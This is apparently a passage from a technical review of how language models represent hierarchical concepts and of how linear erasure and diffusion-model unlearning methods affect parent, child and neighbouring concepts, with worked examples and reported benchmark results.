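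To check that the vectors captured more than a list of words, the researchers fitted each one on 70% of a category's words and tested it on the other 30%. They scaled the scores so that a perfect member would get 1 and a non-member 0. Held-out words averaged close to 1 for most noun categories, while random words averaged close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the words, the average for held-out words also fell to about 0. A vector fitted on some mammals can therefore be used to recognise others, and this depends on the words' meanings.

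They then calculated how adding a parent contrast would change the log odds between pairs of words. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over all pairs.

| Contrast added | Change in that contrast | Subordinate contrast | Change in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
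| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The subordinate contrasts barely change on average, but individual pairs change considerably, since a shift of 1.22 in log odds multiplies or divides the odds by more than three. The edit therefore preserves the balance between mammals and reptiles as groups far better than the balance between a particular mammal and a particular reptile. The calculation also reuses the words that the vectors were fitted on and involves no generated text.

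The same group later questioned whether adding a vector to an activation is the right way to steer a model. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) steered a newer Gemma model from plain verbs such as "maintain" towards third-person forms such as "maintains". Partway through, ordinary steering gave much of the probability to the unrelated word "to". Their alternative adds the vector to the average output vector that the model predicts, then finds the activation that would produce the shifted average. This moved probability directly from "maintain" to "maintains".

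The perpendicularity test measured the cosine between v(child) − v(parent) and v(parent). The cosine was close to 0 for Gemma's noun categories, as the theorem predicts, and results were similar for Gemma's verb categories and for noun categories in LLaMA-3-8B, a larger model from Meta. In Gemma, the pattern disappeared without whitening.

### Would meaningless categories pass the same test?

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argued that these findings are trivial in high-dimensional spaces. They ran the original code on cases where the pattern should not appear. "Joy" and "sadness" looked perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Five made-up categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated objects, also produced right angles and neat polytopes. Animal categories produced the same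 shapes even after they replaced Gemma's trained output vectors with random ones.

Their explanation starts from whitening, which spreads vectors out as evenly as possible. If a vocabulary had no more words than the space has dimensions, whitening could make all the word vectors perpendicular to one another, and any invented hierarchy would then satisfy the theorem. For example, three unrelated words might have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If all three form a parent category and the first word alone is its child, the parent's average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and the child minus the parent is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). The inner product of these two vectors is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. They are perpendicular entirely because the child's word is also one of the parent's words.

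Gemma has far more words than dimensions, so its word vectors can't all be exactly perpendicular, but they can come close. The cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√n, about 0.02 for Gemma, so even random vectors are nearly perpendicular. The polytopes are even less informative, because almost any small set of vectors in such a large space forms the corners of one.

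Park and colleagues replied with new controls in a revised version of their paper. They also estimated the vectors for joy and sadness from the critics' word lists, which the critics had not done for joy in their plot. The two vectors had a cosine of 0.22. The cosine between "sadness" and the difference "sadness minus joy" was 0.68, so those two vectors were far from perpendicular. A small positive similarity between joy and sadness is reasonable because both are emotions and, under the theory, sibling concepts share a component.

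One of the new controls replaced each category's parent with a random category, which moved the cosine far from 0. This shows little, because a random parent fails the test even in a space where nearly everything is perpendicular. If a category's vector c and its random parent's vector r are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between c − r and r is −1/√2, or about −0.71. To pass, a child has to contain its parent's component in full, and in the three-word example it does so just by sharing a word.

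To address that problem, the other control by Park and colleagues shuffled the output vectors among the words but kept the membership lists, so that "mammal" became a random set of vectors inside a larger random set called "animal". The right angles remained, which confirms the critics' point about shared words. They then drew a separate 70% sample of words for each category, so that a subcategory's words were no longer all included in its parent category's. The cosine fell to about −0.2 with the shuffled vectors but stayed near 0 with the real ones.

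The size of that drop makes sense, because with plain averages of random vectors, a child category with half as many words as its parent would score about −0.24 under this sampling. The score doesn't drop for real animal words because their vectors share a component, so different samples of animals have similar averages.

Given the criticism, neither the polytopes nor the right angles measured on complete word lists are evidence about language. The held-out test still is, because shuffled vectors fail it. The right angles measured on separate samples also count as evidence, though they rest on the modest gap between 0 and −0.2. These two results support a limited version of the original claim, that after whitening, the output vectors of a category's words share a component and a subcategory mostly adds something perpendicular to it.

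### A taxonomy from word counts

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain this layout without assuming anything about how a model uses its concepts. They begin with how often two words appear near each other in text. If Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the frequencies of two words and Pᵢⱼ is how often they occur together, their measure is

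Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

Each entry in this co-occurrence matrix is zero when two words appear together only as often as chance predicts, and positive when they appear together more often. Earlier work had shown that word2vec, a 2013 method that learns word vectors from nearby words, approximately recovers the matrix's leading eigenvectors. The layout of the word vectors therefore follows from the pattern of co-occurrence counts.

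On English Wikipedia, Nava and Wyart found that the average of M falls quickly with the number of steps d between two words in the WordNet hierarchy, and they fitted the curve

f(d) = 1.967 · exp(−1.235 d)

Each step reduces the value by about 71%. It is 0.57 for a parent and child such as "bird" and "animal", 0.17 for siblings such as "bird" and "fish", and 0.01 for "bird" and "flower", which are four steps apart.

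The theorem concerns a perfectly regular tree in which M depends only on the distance between words and falls as that distance grows. Swapping the two branches below any word leaves every distance unchanged. Because of this symmetry, each eigenvector can either depend only on a word's depth in the tree or split a single branching point, with positive values on one side, negative values on the other and zeros everywhere else.

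The theorem also orders the splits by their largest eigenvalues, from broadest to finest. This is because the matrix that describes splits of a small subtree is a corner of the matrix for a larger one, and the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is never smaller than that of its corner. The eigenvectors for these eigenvalues correspond to the principal components of the word vectors, the directions in which the vectors vary most.

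Nava and Wyart illustrate this with seven words. "Organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". Applying the fitted curve to this tree gives the following leading components:

| Component | What it separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: all seven words have the same sign | 3.47 |
| 2 | Plants from animals | 2.71 |
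| 3 and 4 | Flower from tree, and bird from fish | 1.80 each |

The third and fourth components have equal eigenvalues, so real data may show mixtures of the two splits. Word2vec vectors and Gemma-2B's output vectors for the seven words followed the same order as the theory.

For a broader test, Nava and Wyart sampled thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet and compared the leading components that the theory predicts with the observed ones. They used only the 11,735 words with a fairly clear single meaning. Both word2vec and Gemma matched the theory much better than shuffled vectors did. They also matched it better than a stricter control that kept the same 15 vectors and shuffled only their places in the tree. The match held without whitening, and a power law worked as well as the exponential curve. In the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model, the match was much weaker but still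 better than in the controls.

Nava and Wyart then repeated the perpendicularity test on artificial vectors built from the fitted curve alone. They used the same estimator and separate 70% samples, and again found cosines near 0 for true parents. Word counts can therefore produce even the part of the original evidence that survived the criticism. They conclude that the layout need not reflect any mechanism specific to hierarchies.

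The experiment shows that co-occurrence is enough to produce the pattern, but it doesn't show that language models have no such mechanism. The theory describes word2vec, and nobody has extended it to the training of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Still, the result weakens one possible argument for removal. A tidy "animal" component in the output vectors doesn't by itself show that the model reasons with a concept of animals, because a table of word counts would contain the same component.

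### Closeness is not inclusion

Co-occurrence counts are symmetric because "dog" appears near "animal" exactly as often as "animal" appears near "dog". Inclusion is asymmetric, since every dog is an animal but most animals aren't dogs. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tested whether concept vectors capture the direction of inclusion as well as the distance between concepts. The study used mathematical concepts because their definitions settle which concept includes which. For example, every abelian group is a group, but some groups aren't abelian.

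Gangloff tested steering vectors for 97 mathematical structures in four models. Llama-3.1-8B wrote up to 90 short texts about each structure. Gangloff then averaged other models' activations at the last token of each text and subtracted the average over all structures, a common way to make steering vectors. Texts about one structure scored higher on the vectors of closer structures, but the vectors didn't capture which structures were subcategories of others. If they had, texts about a subcategory would have scored higher on its parent category than on an unrelated structure at the same distance. This happened in only 49 to 55% of comparisons, no better than chance. Simple word statistics from the same texts gave the same result.

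Gangloff also did not find the perpendicular layout, even with the estimator of Park and colleagues. This doesn't contradict the WordNet result, because Gangloff used activations from whole texts about technical concepts, while Park and colleagues used output vectors of single words. But it shows that the WordNet result may not carry over to Gangloff's setting.

The models did contain the missing information. Gangloff trained a linear probe to tell true statements such as "x is an abelian group" from near misses, in which x is a group but not an abelian one. Given one statement of each kind, the probe ranked the true one higher about 85% of the time in a 7-billion-parameter model and 98% in a 32-billion-parameter one, even for structures left out of the probe's training data. Editing a model along an averaged concept vector might therefore weaken its association with a topic but leave its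 information about what belongs to the category intact.

### Why broad concepts might need larger edits

The coarse-to-fine order suggests that erasing a broad distinction should change activations more than erasing a narrow one. This is an inference, since neither Nava and Wyart nor Park and colleagues erased anything. It follows from the formula for LEACE. With d for the difference between the class means and Σ for the covariance, as before, the mean squared change for a yes-or-no concept is

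‖d‖² / (d · Σ⁻¹d)

When d lies along a principal component, this equals the variance along that component. In the seven-word tree, removing the component that separates plants from animals would change the vectors about 1.5 times as much in total as removing the component that separates birds from fish (2.71 versus 1.80). In a tree one level deeper, the same curve gives about 3.4 for the broadest split, 2.7 for the next and 1.8 for the finest.

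However, the larger total is spread over more words. Removing the plant–animal component changes six words by an average of 0.45 each, while removing the bird–fish component changes two words by 0.90 each. Erasing a broad concept might therefore change more words than erasing a narrow one, but change each word less.

The inference is also much safer for word vectors than for the activations that people usually edit. The coarse-to-fine order is faint in the middle layers, and another finding is evidence against the inference for activations. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) compared word-level concepts in 17 models with the directions in which each model's output vectors vary most. In the four models checked, differences between the output vectors lay mostly in high-variance directions, consistent with Nava and Wyart. But in all 17 models, the activation directions for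 the same concepts lay mostly in low-variance directions, and in 13 models they did so more than random directions did. These variances were measured on the output vectors, so the finding doesn't directly measure how much an erasure would change the activations.

A larger edit does not necessarily do more damage, but Acharya and colleagues found some evidence that its direction matters. They split each concept's vector into a high-variance part and a low-variance part, and added each part to the activations as the model processed Wikipedia passages. In four of five models, the high-variance part disrupted predictions more. In one small Gemma model, it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 4.8%, compared with 1.8% for the low-variance part.

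## What erasing one level of a hierarchy does to the levels above and below

Erasing a concept can also affect the concepts above and below it in a hierarchy differently. An edit that hides every kind of animal from linear probes also hides "animal" itself, but an edit that hides only "animal" can leave dogs, cats and herring easy to tell apart. This asymmetry follows directly from Belrose and colleagues' theorem in *LEACE*, although they did not apply it to hierarchies there.

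### Erasing the children erases the parent

Suppose every animal in a dataset is either a dog or a cat. The label "animal" (1 for animals, 0 for everything else) is then the sum of the labels "dog" and "cat". If X is the activation, it follows that

Cov(X, animal) = Cov(X, dog) + Cov(X, cat)

An edit hides a label from linear probes exactly when it makes the label's covariance with the activations zero. If a parent category consists of "dog" and "cat", its covariance is the sum of theirs, so an edit that hides both "dog" and "cat" must also hide the parent. But an edit that hides the parent can leave the covariances for "dog" and "cat" equal and opposite rather than zero, in which case linear probes can still find both.

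The argument works for any number of children, as long as they cover the whole parent category. If someone erases 200 species but leaves out herring, "animal" may still be readable because of the herring. Erasing "animal" removes at most one dimension, while erasing a label that distinguishes 200 species and "not an animal" can remove up to 200.

### Erasing the parent leaves the children distinct

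A small example has four equally common activations with three coordinates each:

- dog: (2, 1, 0)
- cat: (2, −1, 0)
- oak: (−2, 0, 1)
- rose: (−2, 0, −1)

The first coordinate separates animals from plants, the second separates dogs from cats, and the third separates oaks from roses. This is the perpendicular layout described earlier, in which each child's vector is its parent's vector plus a vector perpendicular to the parent's.

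The average animal is (2, 0, 0) and the average plant is (−2, 0, 0). The coordinates are uncorrelated, so LEACE erases "animal" by setting the first one to zero. Dog moves to (0, 1, 0), cat to (0, −1, 0), oak to (0, 0, 1) and rose to (0, 0, −1). Animals and plants now have the same average, so a trained linear probe for "animal" can do no better than a constant guess. But the four points are still distinct, and the rule x₂² > x₃² identifies the animals perfectly.

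The handwritten linear rule "x₂ > ½ means animal" is still right in three out of four cases, because the guarantee covers a probe's loss, not its accuracy.

Before the erasure, a linear probe can recover "animal" by adding up its scores for "dog" and "cat", because the best least-squares probe for "dog" scores dogs at 1 and everything else at 0, and the probe for "cat" is just as exact. After the erasure, no linear score can be that exact:

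| Score after erasing "animal" | Dog | Cat | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear probe for "dog" | ¾ | −¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
| Best linear probe for "cat" | −¼ | ¾ | ¼ | ¼ |
| Sum | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The sum is the same for all four points, so it contains no information about "animal". The "dog" probe still gives dogs the highest score, so a threshold can still pick them out. But erasing the parent concept makes its children harder to predict with a linear probe. Such a probe could explain all the variation in the "dog" label before the edit, but only two thirds of it afterwards.

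To recover "animal", a classifier has to choose the species first and then look up its category. It chooses the species with the highest score, which is not a linear step, and *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that such a step can undo linear erasure. The paper's example has four clusters arranged much like the edited points above. A softmax classifier with four classes can identify an activation's cluster, which reveals the erased label.

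Ravfogel and colleagues also tested this on gender in BERT's embeddings of short biographies. After erasure with R-LACE, linear probes for gender did at most 2% better than always guessing the more common gender. But when they trained softmax classifiers with only four to eight classes to reveal gender, the predictions did so almost perfectly. Ordinary classifiers may not leak as much. When they trained two-class classifiers to tell pairs of professions apart, the predictions revealed much less about gender.

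The result matters for language models because their last step is a softmax over the whole vocabulary. If someone erased "animal" just before that step, the model might still write "dog" and "cat" in the right places, and readers could tell that the text was about animals.

### Removing "animal" from every possible reader

A stricter goal is to hide "animal" from every classifier, linear or not. No edit can do this and keep all four species distinct, because anyone who can recognise a dog can infer that it is an animal. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the exact limit. It assumes a finite set of possible activations, each of which determines the label A. After perfect erasure, the edited activation Z can hold at most this much information about the original X:

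I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The right side is the uncertainty about X that remains once the label is known. Identifying one of four equally likely points takes 2 bits, or 1 bit if you already know whether the point is an animal. A perfect eraser can therefore keep at most 1 of the 2 bits. It can reach this limit by giving dog and oak one activation and cat and rose another. Someone who sees the result can narrow the species down to two but learns nothing about whether it is an animal. Linear erasure keeps both bits because the four points stay distinct.

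Under this stricter standard, the kind of concept does matter. The bound implies that perfect erasure must remove at least as much information as the label carries. That is 1 bit for "animal" in the example, 0.81 bits for "is a dog", which is true of one point in four, and only about 0.05 bits for a species that makes up one activation in 200. This minimum depends on how evenly the label divides the data, so it would also be small for a label that applied to almost everything.

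### Erasing one child

Someone who wants to remove only "dog" has several options, which affect "animal" very differently. The table gives each point's position after each edit. The gap is the distance between the average animal and the average plant along the first coordinate.

| Edit | Dog | Cat | Oak and rose | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 0) | (2, −1, 0) | (−2, 0, ±1) | 4 |
| LEACE on "is a dog" | (0, 0, 0) | (8/3, −2/3, 0) | (−4/3, 1/3, ±1) | 8/3 |
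| Orthogonal projection of the dog vector | (0, 0, 0) | (4/5, −8/5, 0) | (−2/5, 4/5, ±1) | 4/5 |
| SPLINCE, preserving "animal" | (0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | (−2, 0, ±1) | 4 |
| Deleting the second coordinate | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (−2, 0, ±1) | 4 |
| LEACE on all four labels | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

LEACE moves the dog to the origin and reduces its distance from the plants along the first coordinate from 4 to 4/3. The cat stays 4 away from the plants. Animals and plants are still easy to separate, but the dog is no longer clearly on the animal side.

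Every method that hides "is a dog" from linear probes must make the average dog activation equal the overall average. With equal numbers of animals and plants, that average lies halfway between the two groups. An existing classifier that labels an activation an animal when its first coordinate is positive can then no longer classify the average dog, because that coordinate is zero.

The harm to "animal" as a whole shrinks when the category has more members. If the example had 100 animals and 100 plants, LEACE on "is a dog" would reduce the gap between animals and plants only from 4 to about 3.98. The dog would still end up at the overall average, so its distance from the plants would fall from 4 to about 2.

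Erasing the dog vector (2, 1, 0) by orthogonal projection removes 80% of the squared length of the animal vector (2, 0, 0), because the dog vector consists mostly of its animal component. Real models seem to have less overlap. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.72 between the vectors of parents and children from WordNet. At that angle, erasing the whole child vector would remove about 52% of the parent's squared length.

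SPLINCE keeps the average gap between animals and plants at 4, as intended, but it leaves the dog at the origin and compensates by moving the cat from 2 to 4 on the first coordinate. Preserving the parent category's average therefore doesn't guarantee that the erased child keeps its place in that category.

Deleting only the second coordinate, the part of the dog vector that distinguishes it from other animals, leaves "animal" intact. This erases the difference between dogs and cats, but it doesn't hide "is a dog" from linear probes, which can still detect that a dog is an animal and so has a one in two chance of being a dog. This edit may be closer to what people want when they try to make a model forget a narrow concept, since the model would still treat a dog as some kind of animal.

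With only two animals, the edit also makes the cat unrecognisable, but with more siblings the damage should be smaller. *Displacement Geometry* reports a cosine of about −0.30 between the parts that distinguish siblings from their parent, so deleting one child's part would remove about 9% of the squared length of each other sibling's part. It also reports that the distinguishing part is nearly at a right angle to the parent vector. Nava and Wyart caution that hierarchical structure doesn't depend on exact right angles, so in a real model the damage to the parent may be small without being zero.

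The last row shows the asymmetry described at the beginning of the section. Applying LEACE to all four labels sends every point to the origin, which removes "animal" along with the species. Real activations vary within each species, so LEACE would make the species averages coincide but leave some of the variation around them.

### When the choice of method matters

Holstege and colleagues proved that a linear classifier retrained without a penalty on large weights makes the same predictions after any of the three edits that hide "is a dog", as the Waterbirds result had suggested. In the example, the classifier could separate animals from plants perfectly after each edit.

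Holstege and colleagues kept the network fixed and compared the methods on the last layer of three Llama models, using two overlapping concepts instead of a parent and child. They wanted to remove gender stereotypes about professions, such as the association of plumbers with men, while keeping factual information about gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". They gave each profession a stereotype score and a factual score, and measured how much a one-point increase in each multiplied the odds that the model would write "he" instead of "she". A multiplier of 1 means no effect.

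| Model and edit | Effect of stereotype | Effect of factual gender |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, unedited | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Orthogonal projection | 0.80 | 5.90 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Orthogonal projection | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three methods nearly eliminated the effect of stereotypes. Orthogonal projection did the most damage to factual gender, as it did to "animal" in the example, and LEACE did less. In Llama 2 7B, SPLINCE made the model depend on factual gender more than before, so keeping a covariance constant doesn't prevent the model's behaviour from changing. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers, where it can change the activations too much.

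### Finding parents in the middle layers

The four-point example assumes a tidy layout, and the best evidence for that layout comes from output vectors. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, by Sakata, Ito and colleagues, tested whether the middle layers also represent hierarchies in a linear form that affects the model's answers. Their data covered locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. A typical chain runs from Tokyo to Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. They kept only the links a model already answered correctly.

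Their method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding, approximates the computation by which the model gets from a child to its parent. In Llama 3.1 8B, it starts from the activation at the last token of the child's name in layer 12 and ends at the activation for the parent's name in layer 21. This computation isn't linear, so they measured how small changes in the child's activation affect the parent's, and averaged the result over eight examples. This gives a linear map:

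parent activation ≈ W · (child activation) + b

Running the map backwards turns the activation for "Japan" into a direction that activations for Japanese cities should share. The method predicts a city's country by picking the country whose direction has the largest inner product with the city's activation.

To test whether the model uses these directions, Sakata and colleagues changed the activation h for "Tokyo" at every layer, subtracting the direction for its old parent and adding the direction for a new one:

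h′ = h + β‖h‖ (v(new parent) − v(old parent))

An edit counted as a success if the new parent became more likely than the old one in the model's answer. These edits replace the parent rather than erase it. A success shows that the direction influences the answer, but not that the model has lost the old link or could function without a parent.

They fitted the maps on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others. For locations, for example, they used Europe, the Americas and Oceania for fitting, and Asia and Africa for testing. These are the average results for Llama 3.1 8B:

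| Method | Correct parent identified | Successful substitutions |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation of each parent's children | 40% | 16% |
| Linear classifier (support vector machine) | 55% | 35% |
| Linear Hierarchical Encoding | 75% | 56% |

The other models were Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. The new method was best at identifying parents in all 20 combinations of model and domain, and best at substitution in 18. A small nonlinear network trained to predict the parent's activation identified only 34% of parents in Llama 3.1 8B. This limited comparison gave no sign that the linear method was missing something easy to find.

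Two controls make it unlikely that the results are an artefact. When Sakata and colleagues shuffled the parents in the test data within each level, accuracy fell from 74–84% to 0.7–1.8%, depending on the model, so the method does more than distinguish cities from countries. Random directions of the same length produced successful substitutions in only 0.14% of cases in Llama 3.1 8B, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the successes.

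The edits were not very specific, however. Sakata and colleagues applied each substitution to an item that the model had classified correctly and that had a third, unrelated parent, such as a Turkish city during a switch from Japan to China. The model got 21% of these items wrong after the edit, compared with 19% when the edit used the linear classifier's directions, so the large gain in successful substitutions added little damage.

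The location of the edit mattered even more than the method. Editing all layers succeeded in 56% of cases, editing only layers 1 to 10 in 40%, only layers 12 to 21 in 4%, and only layers 21 to 30 in 0.2%. The model may already have passed the information from the child's name to other tokens by the later layers. If so, erasing a parent from the child's activation in a late layer could prevent every linear probe from detecting the parent there without changing the model's answers.

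### Each domain has its own directions

Sakata and colleagues tested whether one set of directions in Llama 3.1 8B encodes "is a kind of" or "is part of" for every subject by fitting a single map for all domains and levels. The map still identified 66% of parents, but substitutions succeeded only 36% of the time. Using a separate map for each domain raised the success rate to 51%, and using one for each level within each domain raised it to 56%. Separate maps for each level that were shared across domains reached only 38%, so the domain mattered much more than the level.

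Similarly, maps fitted on one domain could often still identify parents fairly well in another, but their substitutions worked much less often, and almost never for some pairs of domains. An eraser fitted on organisms might therefore pass a probe test on companies but have little effect on the model's output about them.

Within each domain, the useful information was fairly concentrated. Performance was best when the inverse map used about 150 to 250 of the 4,096 dimensions, which is still far more than the single direction in the four-point example. The domains used different directions, but their concepts were arranged in similar ways. Sakata and colleagues compared the shapes formed by the concept vectors, using a measure that doesn't require matching items across domains. The average distance between two hierarchical domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and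 a control, such as nouns from film reviews.

### Does a change of parent reach the higher levels?

If the model's hierarchy is coherent, changing Tokyo's country from Japan to France should also change its region to Western Europe and its continent to Europe. Changing the country from Japan to China should leave the region and continent unchanged. The four-point example behaves this way. Turning the dog into a cat adds (0, −2, 0), which leaves the animal coordinate unchanged, while turning it into an oak adds (−4, −1, 1), which reverses the sign of that coordinate.

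Sakata and colleagues edited only the direct parent and then asked the model about each higher level separately. In one successful case, they changed the country of the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco. The model then ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia as the city's region, and Africa above Asia as its continent. The table gives the success rates for locations in Llama 3.1 8B.

| New country | Country | Region | Continent |
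|---|---|---|---|
| In the same region | 42% changed | 85% kept | 85% kept |
| In another region of the same continent | 32% changed | 55% changed | 85% kept |
| On another continent | 30% changed | 56% changed | 63% changed |

The rates for keeping an answer are weak evidence, because an edit that does nothing would also score well on them. The simple averaging method kept the right region or continent in 86 to 87% of cases but changed far fewer of the answers that should have changed. The rates for changing an answer are more informative, since unedited models almost never gave the new answer. Averaged over all domains and levels, the required changes happened in 30 to 45% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 16 to 30% for the linear classifier's directions.

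When the new country was on another continent, the continent changed about twice as often as the country did. The gap was even larger for facts about people in Llama 3.1 8B, where edits meant to change both a person's occupation and the broader category above it changed the category in 71% of cases and the occupation in only 4%. The model therefore can't simply be working out the higher levels from its answer about the lower one.

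A likely explanation is that most of the difference between two distant children is the difference between their parents. In the four-point example, the animal–plant coordinate accounts for 16 of the 18 units of squared distance from dog to oak. An edit along such a step could change the broad category but still be too weak to determine the narrow one.

In Llama 3.1 8B, 2,635 of the 4,035 required changes failed, and in 86% of these failures the edit left the model's top answer unchanged.

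### Research topics were harder to change

The five domains also allow a rough comparison between concrete and abstract subjects. Research topics, such as information retrieval within computer science, are the least concrete of the five. On examples that all four models could answer, the method identified the parents of research topics with 53 to 69% accuracy, but substitutions succeeded only 12 to 19% of the time. For locations, it identified parents with 70 to 77% accuracy, and substitutions succeeded 55 to 65% of the time.

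The wording of the question made a large difference to the success rate for research topics, so it would be premature to conclude that abstract concepts resist editing. On each model's own, larger set of examples, the rate rose to between 17 and 33%. Those tests asked the model to choose from a list of options. When Sakata and colleagues instead used plain sentences of the form "X is a Y", the rate rose to 34% in Llama 3.2 3B, 57% in Llama 3.1 8B and 60% in Qwen3 8B. Research topics were still the hardest domain to change in these three models.

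Concrete subjects can also be easy to read but hard to change. In Qwen3 14B, the method identified the parents of organisms with 80% accuracy, but substitutions succeeded only 12% of the time, the same rate as for research topics.

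## Measured attempts to remove broad, narrow and abstract concepts

Sakata and colleagues replaced one parent category with another. Researchers have tested removing a category outright most explicitly in image generators, where it is easy to check whether a picture still contains the category. Erasing a broad category such as "vehicle" hardly affected pictures of cars, but erasing a single kind of animal also removed many of its varieties and damaged pictures of similar animals. Unlearning in language models harms neighbouring topics too. None of these experiments varies generality or concreteness while holding everything else fixed, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the type of concept.

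### Erasing "vehicle" leaves the cars

Most of the experiments use Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that gradually turns random noise into a picture that fits a written prompt. Its cross-attention layers let the prompt's words influence each part of the picture, and many erasure methods change the weights of these layers. For example, UCE (Unified Concept Editing) uses a formula to find weights that make the layers respond to "cat" as they would to something else, such as an empty prompt.

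*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six erasure methods on a three-level hierarchy of concepts. The top level has 11 broad categories, such as vehicle, animal and food. The second has 79 everyday objects, such as car and pizza. At the third level, each object has 63 descriptions that add a size, colour or material, such as "small red car". The researchers generated four pictures for each of 5,056 prompts and used automatic classifiers to check what the pictures showed.

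In one test, researchers erased a broad category from a model and then prompted it for pictures of members of that category. The table gives the share of pictures that still showed something from the erased category, as measured with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text.

| Erased category | Before erasure | After erasure (range over six methods) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 96% | 92–95% |
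| Animal | 93% | 90–95% |
| Furniture | 97% | 89–97% |
| Food | 94% | 88–94% |
| Sports | 88% | 81–85% |
| Accessory | 92% | 75–82% |
| Kitchen | 95% | 59–66% |
| Indoor | 86% | 57–62% |

The share stayed above 80% with every method for seven of the 11 categories. It fell furthest for "kitchen" and "indoor", though it isn't clear why, since it stayed at 89 to 93% for "outdoor".

The general pattern probably arises because these methods mostly change how the model responds to particular words. After an edit to erase "food", the model no longer produced food when prompted for "food" but still produced a pizza when prompted for one. Whether this is a failure depends on the goal. Saha and colleagues assume that erasing "vehicle" should remove every vehicle, and all six methods failed by that standard. Linear erasure of a parent concept can also leave the narrower concepts under it distinct, but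 the theorem behind that result doesn't cover edits to a generator's weights.

The reverse guarantee, that erasing every child concept erases the parent, doesn't hold for these edits either. Saha and colleagues ran a similar test one level down, erasing all 63 detailed descriptions of a couch. When they erased them all at once, the edited models still drew couches. Erasing them one after another worked much better, although two methods still produced objects that looked like couches.

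The edits also harmed concepts they should have preserved. On average, the share of pictures that correctly showed such a concept fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%, and the loss was greatest for the concepts most similar to the target. For example, after the researchers erased "blue couch", none of the edited models could produce a blue chair.

In prompts with two objects, such as a wooden bench and a bird, erasing the first object also made the second more likely to wrongly take on the first one's attribute. This happened in 35% of pictures before erasure and in 52% to 61% after. In one example, the bench disappeared and the bird turned to wood because the model's attention for the word "wooden" had moved to the bird.

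### Erasing "cat" and testing kittens and tigers

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) started with concepts lower in the hierarchy in *Erasing More Than Intended?*. Their benchmark, EraseBench, has more than 100 concepts, with at least ten prompts per concept and ten pictures per prompt. When they erase "cat", kittens, tabbies and British shorthairs should disappear too, but tigers, cheetahs, lynxes and panthers should not. The table shows how often CLIP recognised the requested animal, averaged over ten erased animals, including cats, dogs and bees.

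| Method | Erased animal | Its varieties and synonyms | Similar animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% |

UCE did little harm to the model's pictures of similar animals, but the erased animal was still recognisable in 42% of pictures. The other methods removed it more thoroughly but reduced performance on similar animals by about 20 percentage points.

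Four of these methods also appear in the benchmark by Saha and colleagues, which allows a rough comparison between broad and narrow categories. After MACE erased "animal", 90% of the pictures still showed an animal, but when it erased a single animal, CLIP recognised that animal's varieties only 38% of the time. Erasing a narrow category seems to remove its members more effectively than erasing a broad one.

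Differences between the tests probably exaggerate this contrast. Many of the varieties have the erased word in their names, as in "polar bear" and "harbor seal", so editing the word affects them directly, whereas "car" does not contain the word "vehicle". The broad test was also easier to fail, because a picture counts as showing an animal even if the prompt asked for a dog and the model drew a sheep.

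Erasing a concept also damages concepts outside its category. Amara and colleagues erased one member of familiar pairs, such as lock and key or sun and moon, and tested the other. Accuracy on the partner fell from 88.5% to between 57.5% and 86.1%, depending on the method, a loss similar to that for lookalike animals. Locks and keys often appear together even though they don't look alike, and Nava and Wyart's work on word co-occurrence suggests one reason why such pairs might share part of their representation. Nobody has tested that explanation here.

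Erasing a painter's style did more damage to the styles of similar painters. CLIP recognised those styles 69% of the time before erasure, compared with 61% after erasure with UCE, 27% with AdvUnlearn and 23% with Receler. With Receler, accuracy fell by about two thirds for similar painters but by less than a quarter for similar animals.

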